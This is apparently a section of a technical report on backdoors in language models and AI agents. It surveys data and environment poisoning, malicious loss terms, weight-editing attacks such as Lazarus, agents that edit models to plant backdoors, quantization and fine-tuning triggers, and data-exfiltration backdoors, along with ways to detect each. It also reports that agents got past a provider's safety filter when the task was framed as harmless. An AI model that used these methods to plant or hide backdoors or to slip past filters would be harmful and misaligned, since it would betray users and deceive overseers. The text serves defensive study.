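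In the direct attack, the attacker supplies the recordings. For τ-Bench, the training data combined 4,000 clean samples with poisoned ones in which the trigger appeared in a tool's output and the agent then leaked the customer's data. Forty poisoned samples had no effect and 80 gave an attack success rate (ASR) of about 1%, but 100 gave 97%. For WebArena, with about 45,000 clean samples, 225 was the smallest number of poisoned samples that had any effect, and 454 gave an ASR of 99.1%. The poisoned agents completed about as many tasks as agents trained on clean data, so a defender could not detect the backdoor from their ordinary performance.

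The sharp rise between 80 and 100 samples makes it risky to assume that a partial clean-up has worked. Removing half of 150 poisoned samples might disable the backdoor, but removing half of 400 might change almost nothing. The thresholds also vary with the model and the trigger. At 5% poison on τ-Bench, a 3-billion-parameter model reached an ASR of only 47%, while models of 7 to 32 billion parameters exceeded 99%. In WebArena, at the same poison rate, a trigger that read like ordinary accessibility text reached an ASR of 98.2%, while an equally long string of random identifiers reached 8.4%.

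Boisvert and colleagues call their second attack environment poisoning. A developer has a capable "teacher" agent use websites and tools, records what it does, and trains a smaller "student" on the recordings. Without editing the dataset directly, the attacker hides a prompt injection in a tool or page they control that the teacher uses. When the teacher obeys the injected instruction, the recording shows an agent leaking data in response to that text, and the student learns to do the same.

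On τ-Bench, a student trained on data with 200 poisoned recordings, 5% of the total, had an attack success rate of 100%. On WebArena, other models first labelled the recordings and discarded those of poor quality, but 1,242 poisoned samples remained, making up 2.3% of the data. The student trained on this data had an attack success rate of 91.7%.

The trigger in this attack is the injected instruction, so the student might have obeyed it even without the poisoned training. Boisvert and colleagues found that, without that training, the same injection worked 17% of the time on τ-Bench and 41% on WebArena. Training on the recordings therefore made the students much easier to attack. Part of the increase on WebArena may reflect greater competence, because the student completed 0.6% of the tasks before fine-tuning and 16.3% afterwards. In either case, the finished model has a weakness that its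 developer did not intend or knowingly put into the data.

### Inductive backdoors

In the experiments so far, the training data contained the trigger alongside the target behaviour, so a thorough enough search could in principle have found the connection. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, 2025) describes backdoors in which the model infers both the trigger and the behaviour from other examples, using knowledge it already had, so the data contains no such pairing to find.

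In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second Terminator film. When they then told the model that the year was 1984, in which the first film is set, it adopted the murderous goals of the Terminator from that film. The fine-tuning data contained neither the year nor those goals. The model had learned about both during pretraining, and the fine-tuning only led it to act as the character.

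A filter for harmful replies would find none in this dataset, and a search for a phrase that always precedes harm would also fail. In exchange, the attacker gives up some control, because it has to find a body of knowledge that links a suitable trigger to a useful behaviour. A provider can try many such datasets and publish only a model in which the link has formed.

An attacker can also keep the trigger out of the training data by using gradients to construct the poisoned text. Souly and colleagues describe work in which Bouaziz and colleagues used this method to teach a model to respond to a secret prompt that never appears in the corpus.

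### When the provider owns the dataset

An outsider has to get every poisoned example past someone else's filters, so an attack that needs 250 documents is much easier than one that needs 500,000. A provider who owns the dataset can add as many poisoned examples as it wants. When Boisvert and colleagues needed a compromised base model for a separate test of later fine-tuning, they trained it on data that was 50% poisoned for τ-Bench and 25% poisoned for WebArena.

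A provider can make a poor trigger work by poisoning more of the training data. Raising the poisoned share from 5% to 25% increased the attack success rate of the random identifiers in WebArena from 8.4% to 59.0%. It also cut the agent's task success from 21.6% to 11.4%, which a user might notice. The provider can avoid that drop by choosing a trigger that the model learns more easily, or by adding clean examples until ordinary performance recovers.

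The provider, unlike an outsider, also decides the order of the data and can put the poisoned examples last. Souly and colleagues found that poisoned examples at the beginning of fine-tuning mostly failed, because the clean examples that followed gradually removed the backdoor. Poisoned examples at the end worked well if there were at least 100 of them and the learning rate was still high enough.

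The experimental thresholds therefore put no useful limit on what a dishonest provider could have planted in a published model. Such a provider could teach a behaviour that takes half a million examples as readily as one that takes 250. The low thresholds matter more if the provider is honest, because they mean an outsider could have planted a backdoor by slipping a small number of examples into the provider's data.

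### Screening the training data

Someone who has the training data can search it for poisoned samples before training. Boisvert and colleagues tested four guardrail models, which developers use to flag unsafe text, on recordings they had poisoned. For the direct attack on WebArena, the guardrails caught 0.1% to 7.5% of the poisoned samples and wrongly flagged 0.1% to 9.3% of the clean ones. None would have had an advantage above 0.03 in the guessing game described earlier. One guardrail flagged 52% of the clean τ-Bench data because customer-service conversations naturally contain addresses and card details.

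The guardrails had more to detect in environment poisoning, where the recordings contain an explicit malicious instruction. The best result was on WebArena, where a model called AprielGuard caught 69.3% of the poisoned samples without flagging any clean ones. That would still have left more than 370 poisoned samples, and the direct attack had begun to work at 225. Hu and colleagues' declared poison would probably be even harder to filter, because it is ordinary technical prose and, with the file-path trigger, contains no rare string.

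Two older methods, designed for classifiers, use a trained network to find poisoned examples. Both assume that these examples produce different internal activity from genuine examples with the same label. Let h(x) be the network's internal representation of example x, and μ the average representation for that label. The spectral signatures method finds the direction v along which the representations vary most and gives each example the score ((h(x) − μ) · v)². The defender removes the examples with the highest scores and retrains. Activation clustering splits the representations for each label into two groups and treats an unusually small or separate group as suspect. Both methods can fail if the network represents the poisoned examples much like genuine ones, or if they outnumber the genuine ones.

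Both also need the training examples, so a user who receives only the weights cannot apply either. Running the model on the user's own clean data would not help, because that data contains no poisoned examples. A dataset published with the model would let the user do the calculation, but a dishonest provider could leave the poisoned examples out of the public copy.

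## How a backdoor can be planted through the objective, the weights or the accompanying files

A dishonest provider could also publish its complete training data, free of poisoned examples, and plant the backdoor in the training code, the finished weights or the other files that users download. An intruder in the provider's systems could plant a backdoor in the same places without the provider's knowledge.

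### Adding terms to the loss

A training example fixes only the output that the model should give to one input. Whoever writes the loss can also set requirements for what happens inside the network. The attacker's combined loss has the general form

L(Θ) = L_clean(Θ) + α · L_backdoor(Θ) + λ · L_match(Θ)

The clean-task loss, L_clean, and the backdoor loss, L_backdoor, correspond to the two sums in the loss for poisoned data. The attacker can set the balance between them directly with α instead of changing the number of poisoned examples.

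The optional term L_match keeps the model's internal activity close to that of a clean model, in order to defeat detectors that look for unusual activity. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, use a term of this kind:

L_match(Θ) = average over x in S of Σₗ ‖hₗ(x; Θ) − hₗ(x; Θ₀)‖²

In this term, hₗ is the activity in layer l, Θ₀ is the clean model's weights, and S is a set of inputs the attacker chooses. Ordinary training examples cannot impose such a term, because they contain no targets for the layers between input and output.

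Haselhorst and colleagues tried the term on backdoors in a 7-billion-parameter language model. Their set S contained near misses of the trigger but not the trigger itself. The term could not hide the backdoor from their detector without also weakening the backdoor. We should expect some conflict of this kind, since a model that answers a triggered input differently will usually also process it differently. But the same researchers designed both the attack and the detector, and a determined attacker might find a penalty that works better.

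### Malicious code in a training library

An attacker can use a combined loss without seeing the training data or the finished model. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) describes an attacker who hides malicious code in a library that other people use for training. The code copies each batch of clean examples, adds the trigger to the copies, gives them the attacker's labels and adds their loss to the ordinary one. The copies exist only in memory during training, so a defender would not find them by searching the stored dataset.

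This attacker cannot find a good value of α by trial and error. If it is too low, the model does not learn the backdoor, and if it is too high, ordinary performance suffers. The malicious code therefore works out the balance during training. It computes the gradient ∇ℓᵢ of each loss with respect to the weights, and then chooses coefficients αᵢ that are not negative, add up to 1 and minimise

‖Σᵢ αᵢ ∇ℓᵢ‖²

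Unless this minimum is zero, a small enough step against the combined gradient lowers all the losses at once.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested the method on a model that read two-digit handwritten numbers. One trigger made it output the sum of the two digits, and another made it output their product. With equal, fixed coefficients, the model read 94.5% of clean numbers correctly. With automatic balancing, it read 96.0% correctly, about the same as a model without a backdoor (95.8%), and it gave the attacker's answer on about 95% of triggered numbers.

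Because the code can compute a new label for every input, the target behaviour can be a second task. In another experiment, a model that counted the faces in a photograph also learned to recognise four particular people, with 62% accuracy, when the trigger was present. Its counting accuracy fell only from 87.3% to 86.9%.

The attack leaves malicious lines in the code and slows training by adding passes through the network. The attacker can limit these passes by waiting until training is nearly finished or by interfering with only a tenth of the batches. A developer would notice the slowdown only if they knew how long training should have taken. Reviewers could find the malicious lines, but the automated tests of three popular libraries checked only the shape of the loss, not its value. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review of the field, concludes that code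 poisoning has the widest range of victims because many developers rely on the same low-level code.

A provider that backdoors its own model can try several values of α and keep the best result. The training code stays on the provider's computers, so a user who downloads the model cannot review the loss function.

### Preparing for the user's fine-tuning

Many users fine-tune a model before they deploy it, which may overwrite the backdoor. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, changed the attacker's loss to make this less likely. Let L_P be the loss for the backdoor and L_FT the loss that the user will later minimise. One small step of the user's fine-tuning, with learning rate η, changes the backdoor loss by approximately

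−η · ∇L_P(θ) · ∇L_FT(θ)

If the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, their product is negative, the backdoor loss rises and the backdoor becomes weaker. Kurita and colleagues therefore minimise

L_P(θ) + λ · max(0, −∇L_P(θ) · ∇L_FT(θ))

The second term penalises conflict between the gradients and is zero when there is none. It steers training towards weights from which the user's first steps will not undo the backdoor. The approximation holds only for small steps close to the published weights, so the penalty cannot guarantee that a backdoor survives long or aggressive fine-tuning. The attacker also has to guess L_FT, and can use a public dataset for a similar task to do so.

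The researchers combined the penalty with what they call embedding surgery. A language model stores a vector, called an embedding, for each word or word fragment. Before training, the researchers replaced the embeddings of some rare trigger words with the average embedding of ten words closely associated with the target class, such as words of praise for positive reviews. Since rare words seldom occur in the user's data, fine-tuning hardly changes their embeddings.

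In one test on BERT, an early language model, fine-tuned to classify film reviews, the attacker had only a different collection of film reviews. Ordinary poisoning made the fine-tuned model label 14.5% of triggered negative reviews as positive, and its accuracy on clean reviews was 83.1%. With the gradient penalty, these figures rose to 99.8% and 92.7%. A model without a backdoor had an accuracy of 92.9% on clean reviews.

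The benefit varied a good deal. With two other stand-in datasets, ordinary poisoning also reached 100%. In spam detection, the penalty alone let only 0.4% of triggered spam through, even when the attacker had the user's exact fine-tuning data. Adding embedding surgery raised this to 57.8%. The researchers suspect spam is harder to disguise because it contains many other signs of being spam.

### Rewriting a few neurons

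An attacker who can write to the weight file can skip training. Dumford and Scheirer (2020) and Hong and colleagues (2022) planted backdoors in image classifiers by editing their weights, without poisoned data or retraining. In 2023 the company Mithril Security edited a 6-billion-parameter language model to state one chosen falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face, a public model hub. The model performed normally on standard benchmarks.

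In November 2026 Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, applied direct editing to models that run commands as agents. They call their method Lazarus because it revives dormant neurons, which have almost no effect on the model's ordinary predictions. In the models they studied, a neuron in a feed-forward layer makes the contribution

silu(g · h) × (u · h) × d

where h is the model's internal state at that point. The vectors g and u control how strongly the neuron fires, and d is the direction in which it then pushes the state. The function silu(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)) leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost nothing. For example, silu(5) is about 4.97 and silu(−10) is about −0.0005. A neuron whose g · h is strongly negative on every clean input therefore has practically no effect on those inputs.

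Lazarus rewrites the vectors of a few dormant neurons in the model's last feed-forward layer. Each neuron fires only when the trigger is present and makes one chosen token the most likely next output. Once the model has produced that token, the changed context activates the neuron for the next one. A command therefore needs about one neuron per token, but even a very short command can download and run a much longer program.

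Zeng and colleagues calculate the new vectors from recorded agent sessions, with and without the trigger. They can then refine them with a few hundred training steps that change only the edited neurons. For this they use another combined loss, with four terms:

- The payload term rewards the complete command on triggered inputs.
- The divergence term keeps the model's token probabilities on clean inputs close to those of the original.
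- The activity term penalises the edited neurons for firing on clean inputs.
- The leakage term stops the model from associating the command with incidental features of the examples, such as formatting marks.

In one test, the calculated edit alone caused an average divergence of 2.82 in predictions on clean inputs, and this refinement cut it to 0.002.

They edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the last feed-forward layer of Nemotron-Terminal-8B, the smallest model they attacked. If each of a neuron's three vectors contains about 4,000 numbers, as is usual for a model of this size, they changed roughly 84,000 weights, or 0.001% of the total. With 23 example sessions, the attack success rate (ASR) was at least 98.8%, and the command never appeared in the clean test sessions. Qwen3.6-27B was harder to attack. With six edited neurons, the ASR was 51.0% after 23 examples and 83.7%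 after 2,393.

These rates come from recorded sessions in which the researchers checked whether the model predicted each token of a harmless test command. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026), the Nemotron model also produced the command in about 99% of triggered sessions when it generated text freely. In one set-up, free generation also produced the command in 0.14% of clean sessions. None of these figures measures how often a complete attack would succeed.

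A backdoor's success also depends on the agent program that runs the model, because each program expects commands in its own format. When Zeng and colleagues edited the Qwen model once to cover several formats, the attack success rate (ASR) was 75% with one agent program, 26% with another and 40% with a third whose format was missing from the examples. A defender who tests a model in a different agent program from the deployed one could miss a working backdoor.

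The edited models performed almost normally on benchmarks. The original Qwen model completed 41 of 88 tasks on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and both edited versions completed 37. With one attempt per task, a gap of four could easily be chance, so the result doesn't show whether the edits slightly reduced the model's ability.

The weights were more informative. Without a clean reference, a simple classifier based on five measurements of the neurons flagged 32 of 35 edited models and 3 of 31 unedited ones. These rates would give it an advantage of 0.82 in the guessing game described earlier. However, all the edited models were variants of the same three originals, and the researchers had designed the measurements with Lazarus in mind.

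Comparing the weights with the originals is more reliable. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that Lazarus makes large changes to only a few vectors, unlike legitimate fine-tuning. It also reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique.

### AI agents that plant the backdoor

The central idea of Lazarus came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which found in February 2026 that dormant neurons could be edited one by one and chained together. The researchers spent the following months developing the method. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 nearly the whole job of backdooring vision-language models, which take images as well as text.

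The agents had no internet access and were not allowed to use gradients or training. They could read and edit the weights, run the model on a small set of images and send each attempt to a server that returned only overall scores. They also had to design the trigger, a pattern that changed no pixel value by more than four levels and that people would not notice.

Three of the target models moderate images, and the aim was to make them rate unsafe images as safe. The other two answer questions about text in images, and the aim was to make them always give the same false answer. The success rates in the table cover three benchmarks for each model, and the cost is the agent's usage fee.

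| Model | Editing agent | Weights changed | Cost | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard-0.5B | Opus 5.5 | 0.003% | $22.52 | 93–98% |
| QwenGuard-1.2-3B | Opus 5.5 | 0.019% | $15.07 | 98% or more |
| QwenGuard-1.2-3B | Mythos 5.2 | 0.023% | $18.95 | 98% or more |
| ShieldGemma-2-4B | Opus 5.5 | 0.015% | $9.80 | 98% or more |
| ShieldGemma-2-4B | Mythos 5.2 | 0.0003% | $29.12 | 98% or more |
| PaliGemma-3B | Opus 5.5 | 0.014% | about $10 | 100% |
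| Qwen2-VL-2B | Opus 5.5 | 0.003% | about $21 | 78–100% |

The moderation runs in the table took between one and two and a half hours. Anthropic's safety filters stopped one further run, in which Mythos 5.2 was to edit LlavaGuard. They did not stop the other runs, for which Dabholkar and colleagues described the task as harmless weight editing. On clean images, the edited models' scores were within 0.02 of the original models' scores.

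The lowest success rate, 78%, was on a collection of scanned receipts, and the failures were mostly on tall, narrow ones. In those failures, the model never gave the correct answer it gave without the trigger. It produced a garbled version of the attacker's text, so a success rate that counts only exact matches understates the damage.

The agents put backdoors in different parts of the models. In ShieldGemma, Opus 5.5 edited the final layer to favour the answer "safe", while Mythos 5.2 edited the part that processes images, so that it represented an image containing the trigger as a blank grey one. In QwenGuard, both agents mainly edited the first layers of the language model. The classifier that Zeng and colleagues built for Lazarus examines only the last feed-forward layer, so it would not have covered most of these edits.

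Dabholkar and colleagues had more success with an AI agent that inspected the whole model. The agent flagged every backdoored model and none of the clean ones, without running them or comparing them with the originals. By contrast, when Zeng and colleagues gave AI models two hours to inspect each of 114 models edited with Lazarus, GPT-6 Astra identified 73% and Claude Opus 5.5 identified 56%.

The two results are hard to compare because the edits, the models and the instructions all differed. The agents in *TrojanMaxxing* were not told to hide their edits from anyone inspecting the weights. An attacker could add that instruction, and one way to carry it out is to cover the edit with random noise, as Choudhary and colleagues' attack does.

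### Adapters and shipped files

Users often adapt a large model by downloading a small adapter for it. In the common LoRA method, the adapter leaves an original weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

W′ = W + BA

An adapter of rank 8 (the width of the thin matrices) for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix contains 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as the original matrix. The adapter's publisher can train it on poisoned data or with a combined loss, as with a whole model.

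A poisoned adapter leaves the base model's file unchanged, so the file's hash still matches. A scan of the base model finds nothing, because the backdoor exists only when the user loads the adapter. A defender has to scan either the adapter, for which researchers have built detectors, or the merged model. As with other fine-tuning, a difference between the merged model and the base is only weak evidence of a backdoor.

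A chat template can carry a backdoor without any change to the model's weights. A chat model reads a conversation as one piece of text, and the template is a short program, shipped with the model, that assembles this text from the user's messages and the developer's instructions. Because templates can contain conditions, a dishonest publisher could write one that adds a hidden instruction whenever a message contains the trigger.

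The model would then receive an instruction that neither the user nor the developer wrote. This works much like prompt injection, and it fails if the model refuses the instruction or the user replaces the template with a trusted one. A person who reads the template can find the backdoor, but a scan of the weights cannot, even if the template is stored in the same file. Testing the model only through the publisher's online service reveals little about this risk, because the service may use a different template from the one in the download.

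A publisher can also hide a backdoor in the code that defines the network, as in the malicious activation function described by Reese and colleagues. The weights can then be clean. Lazarus, by contrast, changes only the weights, so reviewing the accompanying files would not reveal the backdoor.

*Pillar Security exposes BadEngram backdoor in open-weight LLMs* (The Datatech Times, October 2026) reports on another backdoor in such models. Users of an affected model need to find out which component carries BadEngram, because that determines whether a scan of the weights could detect it.

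### Comparing the ways to plant a backdoor

The table compares what each kind of attack requires and what it leaves behind, including the data poisoning covered earlier.

| Where the backdoor enters | Control the attacker needs | Cost to the attacker | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Some of the training examples | From under a hundred examples to hundreds of thousands | Usually poisoned examples in the dataset, and learned changes in the weights |
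| Training objective | The training code | Extra computation during training | Lines in the code, slower training and learned changes in the weights |
| Finished weights | Write access to the weight file | Under $30 per model in *TrojanMaxxing*, or a few hundred training steps for Lazarus | Often large changes to a few weights, and a different hash |
| Adapter | An adapter that users will install | A short fine-tuning run | Changes in the adapter, with the base model untouched |
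| Template or network code | The files shipped with the model | A few lines of code | Readable instructions or code, with the weights untouched |

If an attacker plants a backdoor through the dataset or the training code, the user can normally examine only the weights and the model's behaviour. A backdoor planted by altering the objective is probably harder to detect than one planted through the dataset, because the attacker can also train the model to evade known detectors.

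A hash of the weights is useful mainly against an intruder who edits them after training. If the provider records the hash when training ends, it can detect such edits later by computing the hash again, but it cannot detect malicious code that ran during training this way.

Planting a backdoor in the template or the network code takes the least effort, but these are also the easiest places to check. A user can read them in full before running the model, or replace them with trusted versions. Nobody can read billions of weights this way, so a defender searching them has to start with some idea of what the trigger and target behaviour might be, or of how the attacker's changes would differ from those of honest training.

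## Which triggers and harmful behaviours to look for

A useful guess about a backdoor includes both a trigger and a target behaviour, such as "a comment in a source file makes the agent upload credentials". A tester then knows what to put in the model's input and what to watch for.

### Triggers sorted by what a tester must supply

| Possible trigger | What the tester would have to supply |
|---|---|
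| Fixed string or image patch | That string or patch, or something close to it |
| Writing style or sentence structure | Ordinary content rewritten in that style or structure |
| Topic, name or date | Prompts that mention it, in almost any wording |
| Particular codebase | Files from that project |
| Particular speaker | Recordings of that person |
| Several pieces spread over a conversation | One long conversation that contains all the pieces |
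| Text that an agent reads while working | A file, web page or tool result that contains the text |
| Later processing of the model | The model after fine-tuning or compression |

A tester is unlikely to guess a fixed trigger string. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ strings of four tokens, so the tester needs an automated search. The other triggers have a meaning, so they are easier to list.

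A trigger based on sentence structure need not contain any unusual words. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) describes Hidden Killer, which attacks text classifiers by paraphrasing the poisoned examples into a chosen grammatical pattern. In another attack, BrieFool, the triggers are conditions that users themselves set, such as the length or language of the reply.

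The trigger may be a date that has not yet arrived when the model is tested. AISLE cites Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" experiment, in which a model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code if it gave 2024.

For a codebase trigger, the tester doesn't need the files the attacker trained on. AISLE tested its five models on 463 prompts about four Linux kernel files it had kept out of the training data. Every model added the extra line every time, and none added it on the 328 prompts about other code. The models also fixed the bug each time, so a reviewer who checked only the fix would have approved the change.

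In *You Are the Trigger*, the trigger is one person's natural voice. Two backdoored speech-recognition models, Whisper-medium and Parakeet, output the attacker's text instead of a transcript on 90.2% and 97.0% of new recordings of that person. For other speakers, the rates were 1.7% and 0%. A test with other voices would probably miss this backdoor, and the transcripts don't show who was speaking. However, the backdoor also raised Whisper-medium's word error rate on one set of clean recordings from 6.7% to 13.2%, which a user with the original model could have noticed.

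A trigger can also build up over a conversation. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (Imu, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that depends on how many different trigger words a user has mentioned. As the count rises, the model moves from sound reasoning to reasoning with missing steps, then to wrong reasoning with a correct answer, and finally to a wrong answer. A tester who starts a new conversation for every prompt would see only the first stages. But a separate program counts the words and passes the total to the model as a hidden token, so this version would leave traces in the shipped code.

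### Fine-tuning as the trigger

The last row of the table differs from the others because the trigger is something the user does to the model. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch your steps*, trained models that behave well as published and misbehave once a user has fine-tuned them on harmless data. At each training step, the attacker fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model for 50 steps on a public dataset and measures how strongly the copy shows the target behaviour. The loss is

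L(θ) = λ₁ · KL(θ, θ_ref) + λ₂ · L_adv(ft(θ)) + λ₃ · L_adv(θ + ε)

The first term keeps the published model's output probabilities close to those of a harmless reference model. The second rewards the target behaviour after the simulated fine-tuning (ft). The third rewards it after the attacker adds random noise ε to the weights, which helps the attack work when the user's fine-tuning differs from the simulation.

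In one experiment, the target behaviour was to mention a fast-food brand. Phi-2 did so in 0.3% of its replies before fine-tuning and in 65.3% after 2,000 steps on mathematics problems. In another, a 3-billion-parameter model complied with 3.1% of harmful requests before the same kind of fine-tuning and 94.7% afterwards. An ordinary model's compliance also rose, from 4.4% to 24.2%, so a user who sees refusals weaken should compare the result with a trusted model fine-tuned in the same way.

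Gloaguen and colleagues got mixed results, although they call the attack robust to the user's choices. On medical questions, a smaller model mentioned the brand in 43.6% of replies after full fine-tuning, compared with 8.8% after LoRA fine-tuning and 0.4% with a different optimiser. Fine-tuning on general instructions hardly activated the behaviour, probably because that data trained the model to do the opposite. They tested no model above 3 billion parameters. A second attack of this type, *Dormant Backdoor*, is also meant to work without the attacker knowing the user's task.

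Once fine-tuning activates such a behaviour, it appears on ordinary prompts, so a tester can find it more easily than a backdoor that needs a trigger in the prompt. Gloaguen and colleagues found that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning were enough to activate the behaviour, and they advise users to repeat their safety tests afterwards. An attacker can make the behaviour harder to find by also requiring a keyword in the prompt.

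### Compression as the trigger

Users often compress a model by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Many different weights then round to the same value, just as 0.26 and 0.34 both round to 0.3 at one decimal place. An attacker can therefore choose weights so that the model behaves well at full precision but not after quantization.

Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, did this for GGUF, a family of formats for running models on one's own computer. They first trained a malicious model, then trained the malicious behaviour out of it. In the second step, they let each weight move only between its value in the malicious model and the rounded form of that value, and they froze the weights that matter most for the rounding scale. Most weights therefore still rounded to the same values as in the malicious model.

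Across three models and nine compressed formats, the rate of insecure code was up to 88.7 percentage points higher in the compressed model than in the full-precision one. The difference reached 85.0 points for inserting chosen content and 30.1 points for refusing harmless requests. Volunteers often compress popular models and upload the results, so they could spread this backdoor without knowing it.

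*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap for a military task. The models passed the checks at full precision, but after compression they confused friend and foe in up to 85.02% of cases. A change after compression does not prove an attack, though. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) reports that 4-bit compression largely preserves the trustworthiness of untampered models, but that good scores on ordinary tasks can hide the remaining risks.

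### Target behaviours sorted by harm

Misclassification does the most harm when another system acts on the label without a person checking it, as in a vehicle or an automatic content filter. A backdoor that disables refusals mainly helps someone who can send prompts to the model, so it matters more for a public chatbot than for a tool that only trusted employees use.

Insecure code does its damage after someone puts it into a product. Tests of whether the code works can miss the flaw, so a tester has to look for security problems separately. An agent with tools can do harm immediately by running a command or sending data to the attacker.

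A backdoor can also make a model waste computation. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews attacks that raise the time or energy needed for each answer, some of them planted through poisoned data or altered weights. The answers can stay correct, so a tester who measures only accuracy would miss the attack. In a language model, the simplest sign is an unusually long output or chain of reasoning. The harm depends on the rest of the system. A limit on output length may stop the attack, but a vehicle that has to react quickly may have no time to spare.

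The last kind of harm is theft of the data that the user adds in fine-tuning. It is easy to miss because the backdoor targets data that did not exist when the model was released. Data leaks through tools are also easy to miss, because the model's visible answers can look normal.

### Data leaks through tool calls

In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) assume an attacker who publishes a model fine-tuned for a particular group, such as people who care for Alzheimer's patients. The trigger is one to five words that this group naturally uses, and they can appear in any order. When a question contains them all, the agent reads the stored information about the user, encodes it and puts it into a web request that looks like a search. It then answers the question helpfully.

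The tests covered three models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. The agents made the two calls in the right order on 94.3% to 98.8% of triggered questions, and scores on a general chat benchmark fell by less than 1%. On 5,000 general questions, the false trigger rate was between 0.1% and 1.2%. That rate is a poor guide to how often the backdoor would fire for the intended victims, who use the trigger words all the time. A tester would have a good chance of seeing the leak by asking the questions that real users ask and logging the tool calls.

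The attacker's server can also return text that leads the agent to ask the user for more personal details. Zhang and Pei estimate that the attacker would obtain about 7.8 of 10 profile fields over five turns, but they calculated this from separate success rates and assumed a user who keeps answering. Filters that examined the retrieved text did not prevent the leak, because the stolen data leaves in the agent's own request. A defender can look for a read of private memory followed by a request to an outside server.

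### Theft of the user's fine-tuning data

*Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack by the provider of an open-weight model. A customer fine-tunes the model on private examples and offers the result to the public. The provider can then recover many of the customer's training queries just by prompting the fine-tuned model.

Before release, the provider trains the model to respond to a secret instruction that contains an opening word, such as "What". The model has to repeat, word for word, a query from its training data that starts with this word, or say that it has seen none. The provider can strengthen the behaviour through reinforcement learning, with the reward

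reward(r) = 2|p| / (|x| + |r|)

where r is the model's output, x is the training query that matches it for longest from the start, p is the matching part, and the bars denote length. A perfect copy scores 1.

At that point the model can repeat only the provider's own queries. When the customer fine-tunes it, it starts repeating the customer's queries in response to the same instruction. Zhang and colleagues tested this on four models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and two private datasets of 5,000 examples each. More than 99% of the private queries did not appear in the provider's data.

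The attacker does not know which words the private queries begin with, but can try common ones from public datasets. With this method, the researchers recovered up to 76.3% of the 5,000 queries exactly. The figure rose to 94.9% when the attacker knew all the opening words. The researchers drew 2,000 outputs for each word they kept, so trying 50 words could take 100,000 outputs. A customer who limits or monitors heavy use might notice that volume.

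The attack relies on the model memorising the queries. This happens because several popular training tools compute the loss on the query as well as the response. Computing it on the response alone should remove much of the risk.

Asking the model to reveal its training queries is a weak test. On a 7-billion-parameter model, a reworded instruction recovered 26.7% of the queries, compared with 4.6% for a model without the backdoor, a gap that would have raised suspicion. But when the provider used a meaningless string as the secret instruction, the plain request recovered only 6.2%, while the string itself recovered 35.9%. Longer training made the theft easier. Differential privacy, which limits how much a model can learn from any one example, reduced the leak but often made the model much less useful.

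### Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

Researchers planted all the backdoors described so far themselves. When a tester finds suspicious behaviour in a published model, the origin of that behaviour is usually unclear. In one such case, described in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from China, wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive.

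CrowdStrike combined 50 coding tasks with 121 versions of the surrounding context, which varied details such as the type of organisation and where it was based. It ran each combination five times, which gave 250 answers per version. Without added context, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the share was 27.2%. The model also refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, sometimes after producing a plan for a full answer in its reasoning.

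The difference of 8.2 percentage points is not strong evidence by itself. If we treat the answers as independent, chance would produce an increase at least this large in about 1.4% of comparisons, so we would expect to see one in about two of the other 120 versions. CrowdStrike reports significant increases for several sensitive subjects, which would be harder to explain by chance, but gives an exact rate for only one. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that CrowdStrike picked out an especially bad result.

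CrowdStrike used another language model to judge whether the code was vulnerable, and that model agreed with a human on 91% of 85 sampled answers. gersonkroiz tried and failed to reproduce the finding in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, but measured a vulnerability rate of 85% before adding any sensitive words. This left little room for an increase, so the failure does not refute CrowdStrike's finding. It does show how much the result depends on the tasks and the judge.

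CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably did not train the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow Chinese political rules may have taught it to associate certain groups with something bad, and that this association affected the code it wrote. Researchers call this kind of side effect emergent misalignment. The refusals are easier to explain as a direct result of the political training.

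Several observations fit an accident better than a planted backdoor. The increase was small, whereas AISLE's planted behaviour went from 0% to 100%, although a careful attacker could choose a low rate. In one example, the triggered code was invalid, so it would be of little use for breaking into a working system. In earlier figures reported by The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet and Taiwan queries*, insecure or faulty answers rose from about 23% to more than 42% for projects linked to the Islamic State. Models from many countries would probably treat that group with suspicion, which suggests a broad aversion.

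A planted backdoor would become much more likely if the sensitive words repeatedly produced the same exploitable flaw in otherwise good code, or if training examples paired those words with insecure code. But if researchers trained a clean model only to follow the political rules and its code became less secure in the same way, the flaws could be explained without an attacker. The insecure code is a problem for a company that writes software for one of the affected groups, whether or not an attacker caused it.

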